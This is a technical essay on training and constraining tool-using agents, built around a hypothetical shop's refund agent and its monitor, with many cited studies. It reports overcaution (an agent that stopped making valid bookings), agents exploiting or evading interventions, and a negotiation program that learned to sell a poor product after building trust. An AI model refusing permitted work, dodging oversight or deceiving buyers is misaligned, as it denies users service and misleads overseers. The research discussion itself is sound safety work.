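Penalizing invalid choices worked only on the smallest map, and only when the penalty was the right size. A penalty of 0.01 worked as well as the mask there. A penalty of 1 point stopped the invalid choices, but the agent also scored nothing, apparently because it had learned not to explore. On the larger maps, agents with penalties rarely found a reward. The shop's agent has seven tools rather than hundreds of squares, so its situation is closer to that of the agents on the smallest map.

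When the mask was removed after training, agents trained with it still did far better on the three larger maps than agents trained with penalties, but they had never learned which choices were invalid. On the 16 × 16 map, they picked an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. An invalid choice in μRTS only wastes a turn, so the agents could still harvest something. A refund agent that made invalid choices as often would pay out money, and a shielded agent in Snake crashed, which is why the Snake results look worse.

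Huang and Ontañón also tested a common shortcut that applies the mask when the agent chooses an action but uses the unmasked probabilities in the update. The final scores were mostly as good as with masking in both steps, and on the smallest map the agent even learned to cross the map for extra resources. But the policy changed much more abruptly between updates. On the largest map, the agent needed 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% when the mask applied to both the choice and the update.

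*A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (Wang, Steeves and Liu, 2026) explains how this shortcut fails in language models. Many systems generate training text from only the most probable tokens but compute the update over all tokens. In the three-action example, choosing only between A and S but updating with the full probabilities gives an average change of (1/6, 1/6, −1/3) when both earn 1 point, and the opposite when both lose 1. An importance ratio multiplies these numbers by 2/3 but doesn't change their direction. Using the restricted probabilities in the update too, which is called replaying the mask, makes the average change zero, as it should be when A and S are equally good.

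In experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, importance ratios removed only 2% of the drift. With a 9-billion-parameter model, replaying the mask raised accuracy on held-out mathematics problems by 8.8 points after ten training steps. Replaying the mask made no difference when the model had generated its text from all tokens. The filter in these experiments removes improbable tokens rather than forbidden ones, and these have little total probability, so a ratio changes little. A rule can also remove an action the agent strongly favours, which would make the mismatch larger.

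*Stale but Stable* (2026) gives the formula for replaying the mask during training, which sets the scores of excluded tokens to minus infinity. Its experiments avoid the mismatch by sampling from all tokens. A team that can't allow forbidden calls can't do this, so it has to record which calls the mask excluded at each step so that it can replay the mask.

### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, developed a general description of interventions. They add one element to the Markov decision process: P_A(a | π, s), the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent has policy π. Without any intervention, this is simply π(a | s). A constraint is the special case

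P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) ÷ Z if a is in A_C(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability that the policy gives to the permitted actions. In the three-action example, Z = 2/3, so A and S each take place with probability 1/2. The same notation covers the override, which gives A a probability of 1/3 and S a probability of 2/3, and it also covers damaged robot parts and human supervisors.

Langlois and Everitt then worked out what several learning methods converge to. One is Sarsa, which is related to Q-learning but updates towards the value of a next action drawn from a policy instead of the best next action. When software can change the agent's action, Sarsa has two versions, because the update can use either the next action the agent would choose or the one that takes place.

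| Method | What it uses to value the next state | What it converges to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best action, permitted or not | The best policy without the rules |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from the agent's own policy | The best policy without the rules |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually takes place | A policy that allows for later interventions but not for one on the present action |
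| Direct reward maximisation | Nothing; it compares the total rewards of whole policies | The best policy given the interventions |

Suppose an immediate escalation is worth 3 points to the shop. If the agent looks up the order instead, a replacement would be worth 10 and a refund 2, but the monitor turns every replacement into a refund. An agent with accurate Q-learning values expects 10 points from the look-up, so it looks up the order, proposes a replacement and gets 2. An agent using Empirical Sarsa expects only 2 from the look-up, because a refund always follows, so it escalates and gets 3.

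The rules don't affect Q-learning's target because its equation contains only rewards, state transitions and a maximum over all actions, not P_A. Virtual Sarsa reaches the same result if its policy gradually settles on the highest-value action. Empirical Sarsa converges only if a stable solution exists, and some problems have none. Direct reward maximisation finds a better policy for the constrained setting, but it usually needs far more experience because it doesn't use information from within a run.

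Orseau and Armstrong (2016) produced the first result of this kind. They studied safely interruptible agents, whose learning isn't distorted when someone interrupts them, and showed that Q-learning has this property but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. They also proposed a modified version, Safe Sarsa, that does. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result from interruptions to any change of action. An objective that counts the reward lost to interventions can reward the agent for avoiding the constraint.

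These convergence proofs require the agent to take every action in every state infinitely often. A hard constraint breaks this condition. In the example, the monitor never lets a replacement through, so the agent's estimate of a replacement's value never changes. If that estimate starts at 0, Q-learning gives the look-up a value of 2 and the agent escalates. If it starts at 20, the agent looks up every order and keeps proposing replacements forever. Occasional random choices don't solve the problem, because the monitor also blocks replacements chosen at random.

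The proofs therefore apply to a supervisor who stops a robot some of the time, but not to the shop's permanent ban. The shop should take Q-learning's maximum over only the permitted actions, so that the agent doesn't have to keep trying the banned ones.

### When ignoring an intervention is a mistake

A method that ignores interventions also ignores the ones the agent itself causes. Langlois and Everitt showed this with a small version of Whisky-Gold, a task where an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. A bottle of whisky is on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards the software replaces 90% of the agent's actions with random ones, which tend to lead away from the goal.

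Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky because they valued the squares beyond it as though the agent would still control its movements there. Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which maximises reward directly, learned to go round the whisky.

If the software records the action that takes place, Q-learning treats the random movements as outside interference. If it records the action the agent chose instead, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of how the environment responds and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only if the intervention depends on what the policy does in the current state, rather than on the policy as a whole.

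The shop has to make the same distinction. Suppose its payment service turns refunds into store credit whenever a customer's card has expired. The agent should learn this, because it could ask for new card details first. The shop should therefore credit the outcome to the refund the agent chose. If a colleague occasionally takes over a case for a spot check, the agent has nothing useful to learn from the interruption, and the shop should credit the outcome to the colleague's action.

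### What language-model training credits

Language-model training normally credits the text the model wrote. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to use tools safely, updates the model on its plans, tool calls, refusals and final answers, but not on the tools' replies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same rule for training on example runs, because a model that learns to predict tool results may invent them instead of calling the tool. A monitor's refusal should count as a tool reply, because otherwise the agent could learn to write the monitor's refusals itself.

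This rule credits the proposed refund for what follows it. The monitor becomes part of the environment, and the agent can learn that proposing a refund early leads to a refusal and wastes a turn. Training a language model with visible refusals therefore resembles the methods that adapt to interventions, rather than Q-learning.

This comparison is an interpretation, because Langlois and Everitt's theorems don't cover policy gradients. Langlois and Everitt did test REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, on three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 points, with software that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first action and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to exploit the reversal and earned 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices between the first two actions and earned −0.54. A monitor that judges one proposed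 call at a time is a simpler case, because ordinary policy-gradient theory applies to the agent and monitor together if the record keeps the proposals.

The way software blocks a call can affect whether a trainer can use the record directly. *MENTOR* (2026), a run-time system for language-model agents, has two versions. One refuses the call and gives the agent the relevant passage of the manual and a suggested alternative. A trainer can use the record of these refusals directly. The other version changes the token probabilities while the model writes the call. Calls written this way need the correction for a mask, so the trainer also has to know how the software changed the probabilities.

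Block-and-retry causes the same problem if the software deletes the rejected attempts. In the three-action example, retrying until the agent chooses A or S gives each a probability of 1/2, as a mask would. To replay that mask, the trainer would need the total probability of all permitted calls, which is easy to calculate for seven tool names but not for every possible amount and message. It's simpler to keep the rejected attempts and train on them as proposals that failed.

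### Refused calls in successful runs

Even with a complete record, credit can be assigned too coarsely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, runs the agent several times on the same task and compares each run's score with the group's average. In its basic form, GRPO gives the same credit to everything the model wrote in a run.

Suppose the refund agent attempts one case four times, failing twice for a score of 0 and succeeding twice for a score of 1. In one of the successful runs, the agent proposed a refund too early, was refused, made the check and then paid. The average score is 0.5, so every action in that run gets a credit of +0.5, including the forbidden proposal. If the shop deducts 0.2 for the refusal, that run's credit falls to +0.35 and the other successful run's rises to +0.55. The update now favors the run without the refusal, but it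 still makes the early proposal more likely. Only a deduction of more than 2/3 would make the credit for the refused run negative.

Something similar may explain a problem that *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) reports from training research agents. When a model wrote a tool call in an invalid format, the software returned an error message and let the run continue. Smaller models such as Qwen3-4B often collapsed after about 40 training steps and produced so many malformed calls that training crashed. Rewards for runs that recovered from an error could have reinforced the malformed calls too, though small models may also have been unstable for other reasons.

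A penalty has to be large enough to have an effect without making training unstable. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises invalid actions and steps that return a page the agent has already seen. A penalty of one-tenth of the reward for success made training unstable, one-hundredth made no difference, and one-fortieth gave a consistent improvement. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), a penalty of 0.15 raised the average score from 0.467 to 0.510, and the share of runs that used up their action budget fell from 21% to 13%.

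The trainer can also score the agent's mistake separately from the action it intended. In *T²PO* (2026), the software carries out any usable action it finds in badly formatted output, but still penalizes the format. The shop could do the same if the agent wrote an otherwise valid request with a missing bracket. This wouldn't work for an early refund, because the action itself is the mistake.

These penalties mainly apply to calls that can't work, and agents quickly learn to avoid those. *PGPO* (2026) reports that invalid actions made up 1.69% of the training data from a simulated shopping site, and 0.13% in the last 30 steps. It notes that such penalties don't show which of the valid actions in a failed run were better. Agents have a harder time learning to avoid a forbidden refund, because the call is well formed and would succeed if nothing blocked it.

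### Training on the monitor's verdicts

The monitor's verdict can serve as a training signal. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) scored each run between 0 and 1, based on the weighted share of rules about call order that it satisfied. This score made up half the reward when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, and correct answers and similarity to a reference run made up the other half. On procedures the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. The tools were simple arithmetic functions, so the calls could do no harm and the software didn't need to block them during training.

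In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a rule checker's verdicts to locate the mistake within a run. A small model, Qwen3-8B, attempted tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that includes hidden instructions from attackers. The simulator carried out every call, and the rule checker then replayed the runs and marked the calls it would have refused. Yu cut off the rule-breaking runs just after the first forbidden call and paired them with successful, compliant runs. Preference training then raised the probability of the compliant run in each pair relative to the rule-breaking one.

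The comparisons vary the rejected examples while keeping the preferred ones the same. The table gives the share of runs on new tasks in which the agent made at least one forbidden call, with no monitor to stop it.

| Training | Runs with a forbidden call |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Compliant successes only | 28.8% |
| Rejected examples: failures without a violation | 31.9% |
| Rejected examples: runs in which an attack succeeded | 22.0% |
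| Rejected examples: any failures, 55% with a violation | 20.2% |
| Rejected examples: violations, cut at the forbidden call | 10.3% |

Compliant examples alone helped only a little, much as an agent trained with a mask learns about A and S but not about F. The large improvement came from showing the model its own violations. Cutting the runs at the forbidden call also seemed to help. In a single training run, 9.2% of the agent's runs contained a violation with this cut, compared with 16.9% when the cut was at a random turn. That difference is uncertain because its confidence interval extends to zero.

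The same rule checker chose the training examples and judged the results, so the violation rates partly measure how well the model learned to satisfy that particular checker. But successful attacks, which the benchmark counts separately, also fell from 12.4% to 0.5%. When the checker ran as a monitor, it intervened in 39.2% of runs before training and 8.8% after.

The agent also became too cautious on travel tasks that required it to change something, such as making a booking, and its success rate on them fell from 64.3% to zero. Yu finds that the verdicts are most informative when the training data contain the same kind of call in both permitted and forbidden situations. If bookings appear mostly in rejected runs, a model may learn to avoid them altogether. The shop should therefore train its agent on both refunds that followed a successful check and refunds that the monitor refused, and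 measure how many valid refunds it still pays.

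## Revising the permitted sequences from experience

Training on a monitor's verdicts changes what the agent proposes, but not the rules. The shop can also use its records to change what the agent reads or to change the rules. If it makes these changes only between cases, a customer can't talk the agent into rewriting a rule, and the shop always knows which version of the rules applied to a refund.

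### Workflows taken from past runs

The simplest change is to give the agent notes on procedures that worked before. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents that use websites. Each note, called a workflow, describes a goal and lists the steps towards it. Each step includes a description of the page, the reasoning, and the action as code. Placeholders replace the details of a particular case, so a workflow for buying dry cat food becomes one for buying any product.

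A language model writes the workflows, and the software adds them to the text the agent reads. The model can extract them beforehand from example runs. Without examples, a second model judges each finished run, and the first model turns those judged successful into workflows for later tasks, without human review.

Wang and colleagues tested the version without examples on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on five websites, using GPT-4 from June 2023. The agent completed 35.5% of the tasks. BrowserGym, the best published autonomous agent at the time, completed 23.5% when it had more information about each page than Wang's agent, and 15.0% when it had the same page descriptions. A system with 14 workflows written by human experts completed 33.0%. On the map tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 40 or so tasks.

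Many WebArena tasks share a template, so the solution to one task can be nearly the same as the solution to the next. On a subset with one task per template, the agent with workflows still completed 33.2% of tasks, compared with 20.5% for BrowserGym with the same page descriptions.

The agent sometimes followed a workflow too closely. On Mind2Web, which compares each step with a recorded solution, workflows raised the share of correct steps from 36.2% to 45.1%. The agent found the right part of the page more often, but its score for the actions it took there fell from 60.6 to 57.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the workflows suggested actions that didn't suit the page. They also found that runs wrongly judged successful could produce incorrect workflows and lower later performance.

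These workflows are advice, so the agent can still take any action it could take before. The refund agent could save "identify, look up, check, store credit" as a workflow for late parcels and read it in later cases, but it could never save one that ends with a replacement, because no successful run contains a replacement.

*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises Agent Workflow Memory for learning only from successes and describes ReasoningBank, a later system that also learns from failures. Learning from failures would help the refund agent avoid unnecessary checks or wrong amounts. But if the monitor refused a replacement, the agent would learn only that the monitor refuses replacements.

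### A memory that measures its own advice

A strategy that the agent used mostly in easy cases will have a high success rate even if it didn't help. *From Experience to Strategy* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the effect of each strategy. The system stores past questions, the paths the agent took to answer them, and general strategies drawn from those paths. Each path goes through a fixed state machine, with stages such as planning a strategy and analysing information. When some runs on a question succeed and others fail, the system compares their paths and writes a strategy that explains the difference.

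Weighted links connect the questions to the paths and the paths to the strategies. For a new question, the system scores a strategy by adding up, over every route that leads to it,

(similarity of the old question) × (first link weight) × (second link weight).

Suppose the strategy "make the full check for damaged goods" is linked to two of the shop's past cases. The first has a similarity of 0.9 and link weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and the second has a similarity of 0.5 and link weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The strategy's score is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48. Strategies with higher scores are more likely to be selected.

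To train the weights, the system runs the agent with and without a strategy and compares the rewards. If the agent earns 8 points with the full check in a simulated case and 4 without the advice, the difference of +4 strengthens the links, whereas a negative difference would weaken them. The system also adds or discards strategies, but the state machine and the agent's tools stay the same.

Across seven sets of questions, the memory raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 0.334 to 0.365 and that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 0.279 to 0.351. A simpler baseline, "direct trajectory", scored 0.352 with the larger model and 0.325 with the smaller, so the strategies and trained weights account for only part of the gain.

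In a constrained agent, this method can make good advice look bad. Suppose the rules forbid replacements and the strategy is "send a replacement for a broken kettle". The monitor refuses the call and the agent wastes a turn, so the measured difference is negative and the links weaken. The measurement is accurate under the current rules, but it doesn't show whether the rule against replacements is a good one.

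### State machines recovered from records

An algorithm can also build a state machine directly from records. The one in *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) creates one state for the start and one for each kind of activity. It draws an arrow from one activity to another if the second directly followed the first in some run. It then drops arrows for transitions that occurred only once, unless a state would have no other way forward. The algorithm needs no human choices beyond the definition of an activity, and it always builds the same machine from the same records.

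The refund agent's successful cases use six tools, so the machine has seven states. Its eight arrows are the permitted steps from one call to the next. The machine doesn't include a replacement.

Cho and colleagues built machines from 12 public datasets of agent runs. The machines had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. A language model predicted the next step better with the machine than with Agent Workflow Memory on all eight datasets compared, and the difference was statistically significant on six. Statistics on the agent's behaviour in each state also helped predict failure. On the dataset where it did best, the predictor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one in 94% of pairs.

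A machine recovered this way is useful for spotting unusual runs but unsafe as a set of rules, because each state records only the last activity. Suppose the shop adds a tool for messaging customers. Some agents send a message after identifying the customer, and others send one after the check and then issue the refund. The recovered machine merges the two messages into one state, so it accepts "identify, message, refund", which skips the check. If the records contained single retries, it would also allow any number of retries, although the shop's own machine allows only one.

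Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough to recover every arrow with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ).

Here r is the number of arrows, p is the probability that the rarest one appears in a run, and runs are assumed to be independent. With eight arrows, p = 1% and δ = 5%, the shop would need about 508 runs. For a forbidden call, p is zero, so no number of runs is enough.

### Code that an agent rewrites between games

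The three methods above do not change the agent's permitted actions. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) let one agent rewrite the procedure that another system follows. The procedure is a program that plays three economic games: bargaining over a sum, negotiating a sale, and persuading a buyer. The program stays fixed during a game. Afterwards, a coding agent using GPT-5.5 reads the records, looks for situations the program handled badly, and edits it. The agent can split one situation into two, adjust a threshold, fit a statistical model or replace a strategy.

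Each candidate version must pass a check before it replaces the current one. The check can use replayed games, records set aside for testing, or a limited trial in real games. The coding agent is instructed to change only the affected part, keep the fallback and add a replay test for the case that prompted the change.

Fu and colleagues analysed 725 rounds of development and 12,249 recorded actions. The coding agent both added and withdrew strategies. In bargaining, it added a language model as a judge at round 40 and disabled it at round 186. A strategy called the "plateau exit" lasted from round 552 to round 564. Ordinary code eventually made nearly all final decisions, and the average decision took less than a millisecond.

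The final program ranked first in the competition, but the study had no controlled comparison. The ratings rose as the program changed, and Fu and colleagues say their data don't isolate the effect of any single change. An unchanged program's rating might also have shifted as its opponents changed.

The competition rated each player only on its own payoff, and the revisions favored that payoff. The revised bargaining program opened by asking for 55% of the sum and, before the final round, rejected offers that left it 10% or less. In the persuasion game, the program learned to sell a low-quality product after building trust. A shop that scored its agent on money saved could end up with a procedure that wrongly refuses refunds. The shop should decide which parts of the rules the coding agent may edit, and require a person to approve any change to the rules on payments.

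Fu and colleagues' program could try any legal move, so the coding agent could soon examine the results of a new strategy. The refund agent can't try a replacement while the ban is in force. Better records can still help people find a badly worded step, as when Schabert and Peters repaired a customer-service procedure, but they can't show what benefits the ban prevents.

### Two shops with the same records

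The shop valued the best permitted action for damaged goods at 4 points and a replacement at 9. But the 9 is a guess, and a replacement might be worth only 2 if many claims of damage are false.

| | Replacement worth 9 | Replacement worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements in the records | 0 | 0 |
| Average result of the best permitted action | 4 | 4 |
| Loss from the ban, per case overall | 0.5 | 0 |

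The agent behaves identically in both situations, and its records look the same. Any method that uses only these records must give the same answer in both, so it can't determine whether the rule is too strict.

A statistical model can sometimes fill such a gap if it assumes that different actions share features. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which models an action's reward as a weighted sum of its features, notes that data from an existing strategy may give good estimates for only some combinations of features. For example, the shop's records could show how customers value speed and money, but not how they value getting a working kettle.

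To estimate the value of a replacement, the shop has to send some. If individual results have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the shop wants the average to within 2 points at 95% confidence, it needs

n = (1.96 × 10 ÷ 2)² ≈ 96 trials.

If the shop lifts the ban for a random 5% of damaged-goods cases, which are 10% of the total, it will need about

96 ÷ (0.10 × 0.05) = 19,200 cases.

At 200 cases a day, that takes 96 days. This assumes that the agent sends a replacement in every released case. If it does so in only half, it would take 192 days. An estimate to within 1 point would need four times as many trials, or about 76,800 cases.

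The trial may lose little. If replacements were worth nothing, trying 96 of them would lose 96 × 4 = 384 points compared with the best permitted action. If they were worth 9 points, lifting the ban would gain 0.5 points per case, or 384 points over 768 cases.

Rare losses are harder to measure. If 3% of replacements went to fraudsters, the shop would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no fraud in 96 trials. If each fraud cost 50 points, a shop that saw none would overestimate the average value of a replacement by at least 1.5 points. The formula for n also works less well when a few very large losses determine the average.

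### How to loosen a rule

Fu and colleagues' checks suggest that the shop could record each action the monitor blocks, test it in simulation, and then allow it in a small share of real cases. The shop could then compare the results and change or keep the rule, although any of these steps can mislead.

The log of blocked proposals shows where the agent tried to depart from the rules. It doesn't show whether the agent was right, since a persuasive customer can lead it to propose many undeserved replacements. The log can also understate the problem, because an agent trained on refusals learns to stop proposing replacements even if the ban does as much harm as before. The shop could ask the agent, in a random sample of cases, what it would do if there were no ban, and not act on the answer.

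Simulation can reveal practical faults, such as an agent that sends a replacement and then also pays a refund. It can't establish the value of a replacement, because simulated customers react as their designers assumed. Replaying old cases has a similar weakness. The shop can see that the new procedure would have sent a kettle, but the old records don't show how the customer would have responded to it.

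In the real trial, software should choose the released cases at random. If the agent chooses them, it may pick customers who seem honest, and replacements will look better than they are. The trial should also limit the damage from each mistake. A parcel is hard to recall, so the shop might start with goods worth less than 30 euros. The results would then apply only to cheap goods, where fraud is less tempting. Fraudsters may also ignore an option that works in only one damaged-goods case in 20, then exploit it once it's always available.

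A fair comparison is between all the released damaged-goods cases and all those that stayed under the ban. Comparing only the cases where the agent sent a replacement would bring back the selection problem. In 19,200 cases, about 96 damaged-goods cases would be released and 1,824 would stay under the ban. The margin of error for the difference would be about 2.05 points, hardly more than for replacements alone. The shop should fix the length of the trial beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes a chance difference more likely to be mistaken for a real one. It should also wait for any disputed card payments to come in.

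If the shop lifts the ban, it should keep a small random share of cases under the old rule so that it can tell if the advantage disappears. If it keeps the ban, it should record the size and conditions of the trial. A result for one agent may not apply to its successor, which might detect false claims better. The shop should also plan for interactions before testing several rule changes at once. Allowing replacements and raising the refund limit might each be safe separately, but together they could let a fraudster collect both a replacement and a refund.

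### Exploring within a budget

The 5% share in this trial was arbitrary. The theory of conservative bandits gives a way to decide how much exploration a company can tolerate. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the action it chose. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) adds a default action, such as a company's current practice, and requires that the learner never perform much worse than the default.

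If the default has an average reward of μ₀, then after every round t the learner's choices must satisfy

(sum of their expected rewards) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

With α = 0.05, the learner may never fall more than 5% behind the default in total. The gap between the two sides is its exploration budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows in each round:

1. For each action, it calculates a range that probably contains the average reward.
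2. It picks the action whose range reaches highest, because that action could be the best.
3. It calculates what the budget would be if every alternative action, including this one, were worth only the bottom of its range.
4. It takes the action if that budget is at least zero. Otherwise, it takes the default.

Suppose the shop applies this to damaged goods, with a refund worth 4 points as the default. Each refund adds 4 − 0.95 × 4 = 0.2 points to the budget. An untested replacement might be worth nothing, so the first one uses 3.8 points, which the agent needs 19 refunds to build up. Without further evidence, one case in 20 gets a replacement, which is the 5% share used in the trial. As good results come in, the bottom of the range rises and each replacement uses less of the budget. Once the agent is confident that a replacement is worth at least 3.8 points, it can send any number of them.

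Theorists measure the cost of learning as regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best action. For K alternatives and n rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of the order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows very slowly with n. An ordinary learner with no constraint has the first term, and the guarantee adds the second. Halving α doubles the second term. Wu and colleagues also analysed a simpler method that builds up its whole budget with the default before trying anything else. Its worst-case regret is the first term multiplied by 1/(αμ₀), which in the shop's example is 50 if rewards of 0 to 10 points become 0 to 1.

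They also prove that any algorithm with this guarantee must, in some environments, have regret of at least order K/(αμ₀), so Conservative UCB is close to the best possible in the worst case. In simulations with five actions and α = 0.1, its long-run average regret came close to that of the unconstrained learner.

The shop can estimate the default's value during learning without changing the order of the regret. The guarantee holds with high probability and concerns expected rewards, so bad luck can still push the shop's actual results below the limit. It also assumes that average rewards stay the same and never fall below zero, and that individual results rarely stray far from the average. Fraudsters who change their methods violate the assumption that average rewards stay the same. Wu and colleagues give a version for rewards that an opponent controls, with an added regret of the order KL²/(αμ₀)².

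Losses of 50 points also change the meaning of "5%". To meet the assumptions, the shop could rescale its points, which range from −50 to 10, to a scale of 0 to 1. A refund worth 4 points then becomes 0.9, and 95% of that is 0.855, or 1.3 points on the original scale. The same α now lets the average fall from 4 points to 1.3, instead of to 3.8. The shop would do better to choose an acceptable loss in points and calculate α from it.

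A cumulative guarantee also allows a long series of good cases to pay for one very bad one. Later work offers other versions:

- *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives instead of their expected values.
- *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the budget to tasks with several steps. It points out that no learner can guarantee never to do worse than the default's actual results.
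- *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the learner to meet the limit in every episode.
- *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the expected reward of every single action to reach at least (1 − α) of the default's.

The last of these would protect each customer, but the shop could not give its first replacement unless it already had evidence that a replacement was nearly as good as a refund.

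### Shields that adjust themselves

Some shields learn from experience which actions to block, whereas in the bandit model every action is available from the start and only its value is unknown. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that builds a state machine from the agent's runs during training and repeatedly computes a new shield from it. The method merges situations that have led to similar results, so one accident can lead the shield to block the same move in situations the agent has never encountered.

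Early on, the machine has no information about most actions. An ordinary shield would block them, so Waga and colleagues allow any action unless there is evidence against it. They also merge two situations only when long stretches of experience match, because merging after shorter matches would block safe actions.

In tests on seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs for each, the method reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour in every task. In a car-racing task, the reduction was about 77% compared with training without a shield. In a grid shared with another robot, the number fell only from about 6,996 to 5,623.

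The final agents usually performed better with a shield too. But in the shared grid, the shield lowered the average reward from 0.37 to 0.07, and in a task about staying on a pavement, it lowered it from 0.93 to 0.67. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalised too far and blocked useful exploration. They also point out that the shield limits its own training data, so the state machine may remain incomplete however long training lasts. In the shop, allowing every sequence with no evidence against it would mean permitting refunds without a check until one had been paid to a fraudster.

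*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a more cautious method that starts with more information. The designer knows which results each action can have but not how likely they are. The software counts the results during training and estimates a range for each action's risk, which narrows with more experience. If the range is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

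The experiments covered five simulated environments, with 100 repetitions of each setting. The standard version used a cautious shield and updated it every 1,000 episodes. In most environments, it had about as many violations during training as a version whose shield used the true probabilities. In two environments, the final agents differed clearly from unshielded ones.

| Environment and training | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
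|---|---|---|
| Crossroads, unshielded | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads, adaptive shield | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity, unshielded | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity, adaptive shield | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity, shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

In the gravity environment, the agent visits checkpoints close to a dangerous gravity well. With the shield that used the true probabilities, the agent was about as safe as with the adaptive shield and earned more than twice the reward. So most of the adaptive shield's extra caution there prevented good behaviour without making the agent much safer.

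A cautious shield can't enforce its limit while the model of the environment is still poor. Before the first update, it rates nearly every action as too risky, so it falls back on allowing the actions it rates least dangerous. That ranking is unreliable with so little data, and the agent can break the safety rule while the shield is on. An optimistic shield instead rates almost every action as safe at first. The first update then changes the shield so much that the agent in effect faces a new environment, and in three of the five environments its reward fell for a while.

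More frequent updates didn't reliably help. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes led to no unsafe episodes but a reward of −2.32, while updating every 2,000 led to 8.2% unsafe episodes and a reward of 12.92. In an aircraft task, the more frequent updates made the final agent less safe, with 12.9% of episodes unsafe, compared with 7.0% for the agent updated less often.

Caution sometimes made the agent less safe. In the aircraft task, the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered plenty of data about it. The ranges for other routes stayed wide, so a cautious shield kept the agent on the known route even where a safer one might have existed. Optimistic shields let it explore more routes.

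To avoid this trap, the standard version has the agent explore at 5% of steps by picking at random from all actions, including those the shield blocks. When the researchers restricted these random choices to permitted actions, the agent usually stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route. In two of the five environments, it missed better routes as a result. In some of the others, the restriction made no significant difference to the reward, because the first route was good enough.

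The shop couldn't copy this method directly. It has seven tools, so a random choice after the look-up would be a refund one time in seven, and about seven in every thousand cases that reached this point would get a refund without a check. The shop can instead exempt only the replacement tool, and only after a successful check.
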